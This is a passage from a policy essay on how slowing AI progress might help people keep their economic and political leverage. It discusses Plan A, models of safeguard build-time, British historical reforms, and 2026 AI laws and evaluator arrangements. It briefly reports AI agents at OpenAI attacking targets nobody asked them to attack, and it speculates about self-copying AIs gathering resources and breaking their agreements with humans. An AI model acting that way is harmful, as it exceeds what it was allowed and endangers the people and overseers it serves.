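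The AI would take over a role that reluctant officers have played in the past, with the advantage that no president could replace it with a loyalist overnight. But it would be the only such guardian, so nothing else would catch a mistake in its training. The 2040 date is flexible. Kokotajlo says governments can extend the pause if researchers have not solved the problem by then. Alexander would wait until 2100 for superintelligence if AI advised it, though only after the handover.

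### Slow superintelligence, fast job losses

Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years, but it gives workers only about five more years before AI matches top human experts. AI reaches that level in the mid-2030s, rather than in 2030 as it would have without the agreement, and stays there until 2040. During that pause, companies can still make more copies of the AI, and those copies take people's jobs.

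By 2036–37, three or four years before superintelligence, a strike by the remaining workers would achieve very little. Kokotajlo expects the surviving jobs to be ones where customers value the human touch, as they do with handmade goods, and a government can manage without such work for a long time. It would also need few soldiers as robots spread, and income tax from few people.

Kokotajlo acknowledges this problem, warning that people could become "just mouths to feed". In an August interview with Lawfare, he ranked job losses fourth among the five dangers the plan addresses, behind losing control of AI, concentration of power and a third world war, and ahead of terrorism. He argues that the dividend spreads financial power more widely than faster, uncontrolled growth would, and that honest AI advisers help voters use the power they have. The plan gives citizens useful money and information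 but no bargaining leverage, because neither lets them withhold something the government needs.

The plan provides a way to switch off capital, much as Trammell and Ho imagined, but gives the switch to the rival government. China could destroy American data centres if Washington broke its promises to Beijing, while Americans could only vote or protest if Washington stopped paying the dividend. The German title of a critique from New Work New Culture translates as "The Golden Cage of Post-Work", which describes the Americans' position well.

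Citizens would have their best chance to secure permanent rights between 2029 and the mid-2030s, while many of them still had jobs. It is a point in the plan's favour that the dividend starts within that period, but constitutional protection for it would have to come quickly too. Kokotajlo expects social change to lag well behind the economy, since people would still think at their usual speed even with AI assistants. Warren County, Kentucky, is taking almost three years to turn its residents' votes into a land-use plan, and an economy that doubled every year would grow almost eightfold in that time.

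A more restrictive option, Plan S, would ban new AI models but let people keep using existing ones. Kokotajlo sympathises with it, partly because it would avoid much of the social upheaval. He thinks that over the next 20 years even today's AI would transform society about as much as the internet did. That is still far slower than losing seven in eight jobs in ten years, so people would keep more leverage for longer under Plan S. The authors rejected it mainly because they expect any agreement to break down eventually, perhaps when a new president takes office, and want to have solved the main problems by then.

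Alexander gives the same reason for not stretching Plan A over 50 years. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left it. He adds that chips keep improving, so a small laboratory might eventually be able to train dangerous AI. These are good reasons to hurry with the technical work, but they also mean that citizens have to build their safeguards before two rival governments stop cooperating.

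### Too many unlikely steps

The most common doubt about Plan A is whether any of it could happen. The team behind it estimates a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt the plan or something like it. Kokotajlo also cites a chance of about 15% that the plan would end in catastrophe even if adopted. Together, these estimates imply a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. Alexander sees the plan as a minimum standard, so that voters can ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to a better outcome.

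The agreement may also come too late. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that, without a slowdown, he expects superintelligence to arrive before 2030. If he is right, a president who takes office in 2029 may have only months to negotiate. He now regrets that so little happens in the story before the deal with China, and thinks serious domestic regulation should come first because it is easier to pass and would make a deal more likely.

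A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan neglected politics. If voters feared AI companies as much as the story suggests, the reader argued, a candidate could promise to take them over, and American law might allow it. A takeover would undo much of the plan's effort to spread power, because one government would own the country's most capable AI.

Tom Davidson objects that if the agreement fails, AI could improve much faster than if countries had never slowed down. The plan restrains improvements in AI methods while the world goes on building data centres, which he compares to piling up dry tinder. Countries that started racing again would have far more computing power than in 2029. Under the plan, each side would respond to a failure by destroying the computing power added since the agreement. This response needs to work, because AI 2040 puts the chance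 that the agreement collapses or seriously weakens before 2040 at around 50%.

But that remedy could itself be a disaster for ordinary people. If computing power doubled every year from 2030 to 2037, more than 99% of it would have been built after the agreement. Destroying that share would wipe out most of the machines that produced people's goods, along with the permits that paid for their dividend, at a time when only 8% of Americans had jobs. Employers would suddenly need people again, but many of those people would not have worked for years.

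### Benefits lost through delay

Other critics think the plan would sacrifice too much, because superintelligence might cure diseases in the early 2030s that would otherwise kill people for another decade. Alexander replies that Plan A is slow only compared with an uncontrolled race. In the story, AI at the level of top experts still cures cancer by 2035, which is sooner than most technology enthusiasts expect. According to the Windfall Trust, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI approvingly called Plan A the most accelerationist plan anyone has yet set out in detail.

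This reply works only for people who accept that AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful. Alexander writes that if AI brings just a few clever innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the choice hardly matters. But it would matter to anyone who had to wait for those innovations, and governments would already control the world's supply of AI chips. Krier thinks so much central control over computing power and research is too heavy-handed because it leaves little room to experiment.

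## Why extra time gets used or wasted

Ten extra years protect people only if someone uses enough of that time to build safeguards. In *AI 2040*, AI matches top human experts in the mid-2030s, which leaves about nine years before people lose most of their leverage. Whether that is enough depends on how long the safeguards take to build and how soon the work starts.

### How long a safeguard needs

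The model that follows is only an illustration, and its figures do not come from any study. A safeguard takes *b* years to build, from the first serious work until officials enforce it. People keep enough influence to enact it for *h* years, but they let a fraction *f* of that period pass before they start. This leaves *h*(1 − *f*) years for the work, so they finish in time only if

*h* ≥ *b* / (1 − *f*).

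A safeguard that takes 12 years of work requires people to keep their influence for 12 years if they start at once, 24 years if they lose half of the total time, and 60 years if they lose four-fifths of it.

The benefit of slowing down depends on how the delay changes when people have more time:

| When people start | Influence needed for a 12-year safeguard | Working time gained from ten extra years |
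|---|---|---|
| At once | 12 years | 10 years |
| After ten years, however long the period | 22 years | 10 years |
| Halfway through the period | 24 years | 5 years |
| Four-fifths of the way through | 60 years | 2 years |
| When eight years remain | No period is long enough | None |

Gradualists tend to assume that safeguards lag behind AI by a fixed delay, such as the time it takes to draft a law. If so, slowing AI down works very well. But it achieves nothing if people start work on safeguards only when the danger looks close, because a slowdown postpones that start as much as the danger.

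The *AI 2040* timetable leaves nine years to put safeguards in place. A safeguard that takes 12 years would come too late even if work began today, but one that takes five would be ready in time if no more than four years were lost.

The time needed to establish new institutions may also grow while people wait. Sterri argues in *AI and the Transition Paradox* that these institutions become harder to win as AI replaces more workers, because workers lose the power to push for them. If the work would take 12 years if started now, and each year of waiting adds six months, people with 24 years of influence left could wait eight years before starting, instead of the 12 they would have if waiting added no time.

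AI could shorten the work by drafting laws or testing tax systems, but some steps will stay slow. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate and that superintelligence might not speed this up much. MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave some other work for later, such as searching for new drugs by hand, which makes little sense if AI will soon do it far faster. The early years are better spent on safeguards that need votes and negotiations.

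### What causes the delay

Gradual change rarely gives people an obvious moment to act, which Forethought calls a "boiling the frog" problem. If an agency hands AI 5% of the decisions its officials still make every year, no single year looks alarming, but after 20 years officials make only 36% of the decisions. A risk with a date attached is easier to take seriously. Before the first atomic test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. An agency that hands over another 5% of its decisions has no such test to prepare for, and each uneventful year makes the people who gave warnings look more foolish.

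A slower transition also gives those who gain from AI more time to organise. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes a hypothetical "AI-loyalist" bloc made up of the owners and staff of AI companies, their suppliers and other firms whose income depends on AI's growth. It would have votes as well as money. Because the bloc would grow as AI spread, a longer transition could strengthen opposition to safeguards and delay them further.

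Governments that want a safeguard may still wait for other countries to adopt it first. Forethought warns that careful countries might lower their standards to keep up with ones that cut corners. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks the two countries probably need an agreement. If he is right, the years spent negotiating it would leave less time for everything else.

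Officials can also lose the skills they need to govern. After their clinics adopted AI, Polish doctors found fewer growths when they worked without it. A ministry that relied on AI to write its rules might likewise lose the people who could tell whether the rules would work. It would then have to rebuild that expertise before it could build new safeguards.

### The "policy myopia" model

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that this loss of skill reinforces itself. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower but larger risks. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that compete for attention make crises seem more urgent, so governments move money and experts away from prevention. Human deliberation looks slow, so governments delegate more decisions to AI. Officials then get less practice and become less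 able to challenge the AI, which keeps applying the values its designers gave it years before.

Sahoo puts this into two equations. Let *C* be people's capacity to challenge and change AI recommendations, and *D* the share of decisions made without human deliberation. *U* is 1 in a year when people's capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Then

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ × (1 − *δD*ₜ − *αU*ₜ)

*D*ₜ = *g*(*S*ₜ, 1/*C*ₜ).

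In the second equation, delegation increases with *S*, the extent to which AI amplifies attention-grabbing issues, and increases further as human capacity falls. Sahoo sets *δ*, the annual loss from delegation, at 8%, and *α*, the annual loss from disuse, at 9%. With full delegation and no practice, capacity shrinks by 17% a year, leaving about 6% after 15 years.

In Sahoo's simulation, capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, when rebuilding it would cost more than institutions would be willing to pay. Formal channels for challenging decisions, together with guaranteed funding for important problems, delay this to between 25 and 35 years. Without these safeguards, it happens after 40 to 50 years if capacity is lost more slowly and after 8 to 12 if it is lost faster. Capacity collapses in every version, which Sahoo treats as evidence that the conclusion is robust.

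But the first equation makes decline almost inevitable, because nothing in it lets capacity grow. Governments can rebuild capacity by hiring experts, training staff and taking decisions back from machines. If they restored 10% of the missing capacity each year, capacity would settle at about 37% of its original level instead of approaching zero, even with full delegation and no practice. Whether real institutions recover that quickly is an empirical question that running the simulation with other values of *δ* and *α* cannot answer. Sahoo also claims that a society that starts with high capacity can keep delegation in check. In this equation, however, high initial capacity only postpones the decline, unless delegation stops completely and people keep using their skills.

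The evidence behind the numbers is weak too. To show that unused skills fade by 10% to 20% a month, Sahoo cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, a paper about whether people forget words within seconds. As a historical test, Sahoo estimates that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after inflation, and from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those percentages cannot be right, because the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion is about 5% of that. Lower spending also would not prove that officials had lost the ability to plan.

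Sahoo acknowledges that the parameters are uncertain and that one country's budget is not enough to validate the model. Sahoo also suggests measures that researchers could collect directly, such as how long experts stay in prevention jobs and how often people challenge AI recommendations. If challenges became rarer in agencies that delegated more, while the AI's error rate stayed the same, that would be evidence for the theory.

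One of Sahoo's remedies makes sense even without the simulation. A constitution could protect the budgets of institutions that work on long-term risks, so that governments could not cut them in a crisis. Work on safeguards could then start before the public was alarmed. The protection would waste some money, and it would need a supermajority to pass while voters were focused on other issues.

### Wages and children in British factories

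History offers some evidence on what ends a delay. Sterri contrasts two explanations of how rich countries came to protect ordinary people. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that countries spend more on education, health care and social insurance as they grow richer because their citizens want them to. Sterri gives more credit to strikes, full employment and elites' fear of revolution. An AI boom should help to produce its own safeguards if Pinker is right, but if Sterri is right, it will weaken the people who would have to demand them.

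In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. Other historians, including Gregory Clark, find that wages started growing earlier. In Allen's explanation, owners invested their high profits in more machinery, which eventually made workers more productive and better paid. This didn't require a law, because people still had to run the machines. If owners can invest in AI that runs itself, waiting may not raise wages a second time.

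Protecting factory children required laws. In 1784 doctors investigated a fever at a cotton mill near Manchester and recommended shorter hours for the children who worked there. Parliament acted in 1802, limiting mill apprentices, many of them from poorhouses, to 12 hours a day. The act left enforcement to unpaid visitors chosen by local magistrates, and many mills ignored it. It also did not cover the growing number of children who lived with their parents. An 1819 act covered all children in cotton mills and barred those under nine from working there, but still relied on magistrates to enforce it.

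The 1833 Factory Act finally created professional inspectors whose job was to find violations. They reported to the central government and could enter a mill without the owner's permission, though there were only four of them for several thousand mills. In England and Wales, they also had no official birth certificates to check children's ages against until 1837.

The inspectors came 49 years after the doctors' report, but the campaign that produced them lasted only about three years. It began in 1830, when Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire land agent, published a letter comparing child labour in the local mills to slavery. Workers formed committees to demand shorter hours, and in 1832 a parliamentary committee heard testimony from people who had worked in the mills as children. Some manufacturers also had reasons to support the law. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that it favoured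 large steam-powered mills over smaller water-powered ones, which needed to work long hours whenever the rivers were high.

This only partly supports Sterri. The children had no votes and little power to strike, but they had influential allies, including adult workers who hoped that limits on children's hours would shorten their own. People who lost their usefulness because of AI might also find allies, but those allies would need to still have some power and something to gain.

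### Votes for working men

Prime Minister William Pitt proposed a modest reform of Parliament in 1785, but the House of Commons rejected it. Parliament first extended the vote substantially in 1832, to about one man in seven, and then again in 1867 and 1884. Many new voters could not vote freely until 1872, when the secret ballot made it harder for landlords and employers to punish them for their choice.

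Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), argue that Western elites extended the vote because they feared revolt. Elites could promise to spend more on the poor, but the poor would expect them to break the promise once the threat passed. Giving the poor the vote made the promise more believable because it gave them a lasting way to enforce it.

Local evidence suggests that fear of unrest contributed to Britain's Reform Act of 1832. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places near the Swing Riots of 1830, in which farm labourers smashed threshing machines, were more likely to elect supporters of reform the next year. Fear explains the Reform Act of 1867 less fully. Crowds had broken into Hyde Park the previous summer, but the Conservatives and Liberals were also competing to claim credit for reform. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico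 (2004) argued that many members of the elite wanted a wider franchise because it would make politicians spend more on public services and less on favours.

Rivalry within an elite could help people even after they have lost the power to revolt. For example, two AI companies might each support a citizens' dividend to gain an advantage over the other. But political parties competed for working men's support partly because they expected those men's votes to count, so this kind of help may not last long if elections stop mattering.

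### Climate policy since 1992

Climate change resembles gradual disempowerment more closely, because the harm builds up slowly and each country is tempted to wait for the others. Governments set up an international scientific panel in 1988 and signed a framework treaty in 1992. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for rich countries, but it did not take effect until 2005. That year the European Union began fining companies that emitted more carbon dioxide than their permits allowed. No comparable enforcement exists worldwide. The 2015 Paris Agreement lets countries choose their own targets and has no penalties for missing them, and the United States has left it twice.

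Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about two-thirds higher in 2024 than in 1992. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, helped delay cuts by lobbying against binding limits throughout the 1990s. So did the US Senate, which voted 95–0 in July 1997 against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

Technology did more than diplomacy to end the delay in cutting emissions. German subsidies and Chinese factories helped cut the price of solar panels by about 90% in the 2010s, and countries began to compete to make and install them. Cutting emissions had become cheaper, so a country risked less by acting first. Limiting AI is likely to get harder instead, because each improvement in AI increases the disadvantage of not using it.

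| | Recognition | Law | Enforcement | What broke the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory children | 1784 | 1802 and 1819 | 1833 | A workers' campaign, published testimony and support from some manufacturers |
| Votes for working men | 1785 | 1832, 1867 and 1884 | 1872, with the secret ballot | Fear of revolt and competition between parties |
| Climate change | 1988 | 1992 and 1997 | 2005 in the EU, none worldwide | Cheaper clean energy, and only in part |

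These cases cannot prove that delay takes up a fixed share of the time available. Nobody involved faced a known deadline, and anyone can make the formula fit a finished case by choosing *f* afterwards. The cases are also slow ones, and some problems are dealt with faster. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain refrigerants and aerosol gases could destroy the ozone layer, and the treaty limiting them took effect in 1989. Only a few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were being developed, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which removed much of the advantage of refusing to sign. AI also has few leading producers, and a treaty could restrict chip sales to countries that refused to join, but AI has no obvious substitute.

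A more worrying difference between these cases and AI is that British workers were gaining influence while they waited for protection. Parliament repealed its ban on trade unions in 1824, employers needed more workers, and each extension of the vote made the next one easier to demand. The half-century delay damaged many children's health, but reformers were still able to win protection afterward. If AI steadily reduces people's influence, a campaign that starts 46 years late may never succeed.

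### Chances that disappear early

Some opportunities may close well before people lose their leverage. Forethought gives the example of autonomous weapons. Governments are setting norms for them now, and those norms could affect for decades how many drones each country builds. Officials and company heads also usually serve for years, so whoever is in charge when superintelligence arrives will probably have taken the job some time earlier.

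MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power are easier to reach while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of gaining all the wealth from superintelligence and an 80% chance of gaining none. It might exchange this gamble for a guaranteed 20% share, since the first fifth of such enormous wealth is worth far more to its people than the last. Once the country knows it has won, it has no reason to make the exchange. The same applies within countries. Nearly everyone in the United States might now support rules to stop a tiny group from seizing the government, but the people who turn out to be able to seize it will resist those rules.

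Extra years would therefore be worth much less after the winners become clear than before. This assumes that a promise made before anyone knew who would win would still bind the winner, but Alaska's dividend formula shows how easily a government can stop following a rule it made in advance.

### Whether it is too early to pause

Even if safeguards have to come early, a pause could be wasted if it begins before enough people want to use it. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, and the conversation is subtitled "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake".

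Extra time could be wasted if people come to understand the risk only as AI becomes more capable. Suppose voters will demand safeguards only after AI has replaced one office worker in five. A five-year pause that began when AI had replaced one in ten would prolong voters' influence by five years without giving them more reason to use it. If the pause began after voters were alarmed, all five years could go toward building safeguards.

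However, companies could keep deploying existing models during a pause in developing new ones, so more voters could lose their jobs and become alarmed. The government would also have to explain publicly why it had halted its most valuable industry, and many people might then take the danger seriously for the first time.

Waiting for the public to understand also carries a risk, and Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about its size. Kokotajlo thinks there is a better than even chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through rapid self-improvement. Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and does not expect full automation until about 2040. If Kokotajlo is right, a country that waits until 2029 for public opinion to catch up will more likely than not have waited too long. If Erdil is right, it will probably have another decade, but it will still have taken a one-in-five risk of being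 too late. Both agreed that even the lower figure calls for a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty.

Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, partly because it would show China that the United States was serious about a deal. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. Grace also doubts that a society that stopped would never restart, comparing the fear to that of a person on fire who refuses water in case he can never get warm again. These are good arguments for someone worried mainly about losing control of AI in the next few years, but weaker ones for using a pause to protect people's jobs and influence. Grace thinks it is safe to stop because people would remain keen to restart, and they could well do so before anyone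 had built the safeguards.

### Institutions that may not be able to use the time

All of this assumes that governments could build safeguards if they tried. Some critics doubt that even today's institutions respond to ordinary people well enough to do so. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared what Americans at different incomes wanted on 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 with the policies that resulted. It found that the average citizen's preferences had almost no effect on the outcome after controlling for those of the rich and of interest groups.

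Their result is less bleak than it sounds, because middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the same questions, as Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in 2017. When the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. But the safeguards that matter here are the ones most likely to divide them, such as taxing the owners of AI to pay everyone else. If institutions already handle such conflicts badly, some of the extra time would be needed to repair those institutions, which makes *b* longer.

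A bleaker argument is that even a smooth transition would end badly. Suppose the first powerful AIs are fairly kind and agree to leave the Earth to humans. AIs can copy and alter themselves, so those most eager to gather resources would multiply fastest, and within decades their descendants might no longer care about the agreement. AIs and people who did care could prevent this by setting lasting limits on such growth, but only while they were still the stronger side.

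This goes well beyond any evidence from existing institutions, but it does consider how long a safeguard lasts, which the build-time model leaves out. A protection with a 2% chance of repeal each year has only a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. While people still have influence, they can win back a law they have lost, but once they lose that influence, a single repeal may be permanent.

### Societies that react

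Pessimistic scenarios can also underestimate how much people will resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe many ways one loss leads to another, but few ways people notice and resist. It argues that people respond to their beliefs about a technology as well as to its measurable effects. Fear of AI could therefore cause an abrupt political change before AI is powerful enough to cause one, which the paper calls a "social singularity". In the build-time model, such a change could make *f* drop suddenly.

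According to the paper, the response will probably vary between countries. The European Union, for example, has stronger traditions of market regulation and social insurance, and may absorb job losses with less conflict. The paper also notes that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the workers displaced by earlier machines.

But resistance does not always produce a safeguard. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines from 1811, acted promptly and knew clearly what they stood to lose. The government sent thousands of troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Unions were illegal and most workers could not vote, so they had no easy way to change the law.

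When the contract of Hollywood's screenwriters expired in May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, they went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Their new contract barred studios from requiring them to use AI and from treating its output as a writer's work. The writers had a union, the studios still needed scripts, and the old contract's expiry date kept the two sides from putting off the question indefinitely.

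## What governments and companies have done with the time since 2025

Since 2025, three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and the heads of several leading AI companies have called for slower progress. Most of this effort aims to prevent accidents and misuse, and much less of it would help people keep their influence as AI takes over their work.

### What the slowdown would be for

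In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down first. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

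The signatories wanted the option of buying time "to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". The statement doesn't mention jobs, wealth or citizens' bargaining power. Some signatories raised broader concerns in personal comments. Stephanie Chan of Google, for example, wrote that AI may progress far faster than societies and states can adapt.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate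 of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei would spend the time mainly on alignment, making AI systems behave as people intend. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also names economic disruption as a serious risk, and says slower progress would give the public more time to deliberate about how to use AI. But a year or two is not long for public deliberation, since Warren County's land-use plan alone is taking almost three years.

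He also argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. This is reasonable for technical research, but it doesn't apply to most safeguards against gradual disempowerment. A legislature could have started to broaden its consumption tax in 2023 without studying AI models, although few legislators would have seen the need.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The government could also block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security,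 among other things, but an AI that passed those three checks could still replace most of a country's workers.

Other parts of the essay do more for citizens' influence. Amodei opposes weakening people's right to sue AI companies for harm and wants a federal law to let states pass stricter ones in most areas. Lawsuits and state elections are forms of explicit control. His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is more specific about wealth and calls for new tax revenue if AI causes unprecedented unemployment.

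### How much time the proposals would gain

Anthropic has started to follow some of these principles without waiting for a law. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company will test a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

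Lifland welcomed these steps but estimated that they would gain little time:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are middle estimates from a model with wide uncertainty. The figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay gains only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the gain.

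The last column matters most for bargaining leverage, because office workers lose much of that leverage once AI can do their jobs. If a safeguard takes five years to build, five months is only a twelfth of the time needed.

Lifland wants a much longer slowdown, until developers know with high confidence how to build superintelligence safely. His group's Plan A also includes a citizens' dividend, but his reply to Amodei is mainly about preventing dangerous AI and reaching a deal with China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls even Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate", though Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about lawsuits and state laws. He concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, except for "the economic and social impacts". Gradual disempowerment would begin with those impacts, so even a safety programme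 that worked as intended could fail to prevent it.

### Voluntary promises and unfinished bills in Washington

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all and pointed out that Amodei wanted to slow the race his company was winning.

So far, the US federal government has mostly left AI companies to regulate themselves. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government review powerful models before their release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for each review. PPC Land reports that Trump delayed signing it after industry objected, and that the final order allows 30 days.

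On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page safety accord. Under the accord, companies should monitor their own models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

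The White House has also opposed at least one state AI bill. It called a frontier AI bill proposed by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a state senator.

Congress has come closer to a binding rule. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept such an override. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated her to support the bill. A visible danger therefore helped produce the bill, and a gradual loss of influence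 is much less likely to prompt legislation in this way.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of their draft as the FRONTIER Act. It would apply most strictly to developers that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development over three years. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, these companies would have to hire a licensed outside verifier and open their records to it. Every six months the verifier would tell the company and the Commerce Department whether the company was doing enough about catastrophic risks. Like Sanders's bill for a sovereign wealth fund, the act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

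### What three state laws require

States have gone further than Congress. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main duties:

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with the most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
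| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

A safety framework is a company's own account of how it tests for serious dangers and what it will do about them. These laws let the public compare what a company promised with what it did. The Illinois audits will go further by having an outsider check the company's conduct.

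The laws mainly guard against catastrophes. SB 53, for example, defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with weapons of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. This definition would not cover a state that replaced all its caseworkers with AI over ten years, because there would be no single incident and the AI would have done what the state wanted.

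SB 53's whistleblower protection comes closest to preserving human leverage, because employees who can safely report a catastrophic danger have more power to resist their managers. But the protection becomes less useful as companies replace those employees with AI. The law also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could widen access to AI if the state funds it, though this is still far from giving each citizen a share.

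Penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent more than that on computing every 15 minutes, on average. A published violation might cost a company more in lost customers and lawsuits than in fines.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organization works within an agreed scope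 and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic gave METR internal data, and in November METR said the company's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. Outsiders with only public information would have struggled to show this. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The public therefore could not check much of METR's reasoning.

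The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct, while METR can only publish. Amodei wants a law requiring embedded evaluators at every frontier company, which would stop a company from ending the arrangement after a bad report. Even then, the evaluators would check whether AI was safe and whether companies kept their promises, and citizens would still need a way to act on the findings.

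### Where the four safeguards stand

Governments have done more on some of the four safeguards than on others. The table gives their status in early December 2026:

| Safeguard | Measure | Status | Date | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision | EU right not to face a solely automated decision | Law in force | Since May 2018 | Depends on how people use the system |
| Human decision | Human oversight of high-risk AI in the EU | Law enacted | Applies from 2 December 2027 | No proof that reviewers catch errors |
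| Human decision | AI prescriptions for acne in Utah | Pilot | Since 5 October 2026 | Human review shrinks by design |
| Shared wealth | "Trump accounts" for American children | Law in force | Enacted July 2025 | AI profits do not fund them |
| Shared wealth | Sanders's AI sovereign wealth fund | Formal proposal | 2026 | Annual payments depend on Congress |
| Bargaining leverage | Local limits on data centres | Mostly law enacted | Votes of 3 November 2026 | States can often overrule them |
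| Bargaining leverage | California's protection for AI whistleblowers | Law in force | Since January 2026 | Covers catastrophic dangers |
| Civic oversight | Engaged California's consultation on AI | Pilot | Report of 13 October 2026 | The next governor can ignore it |
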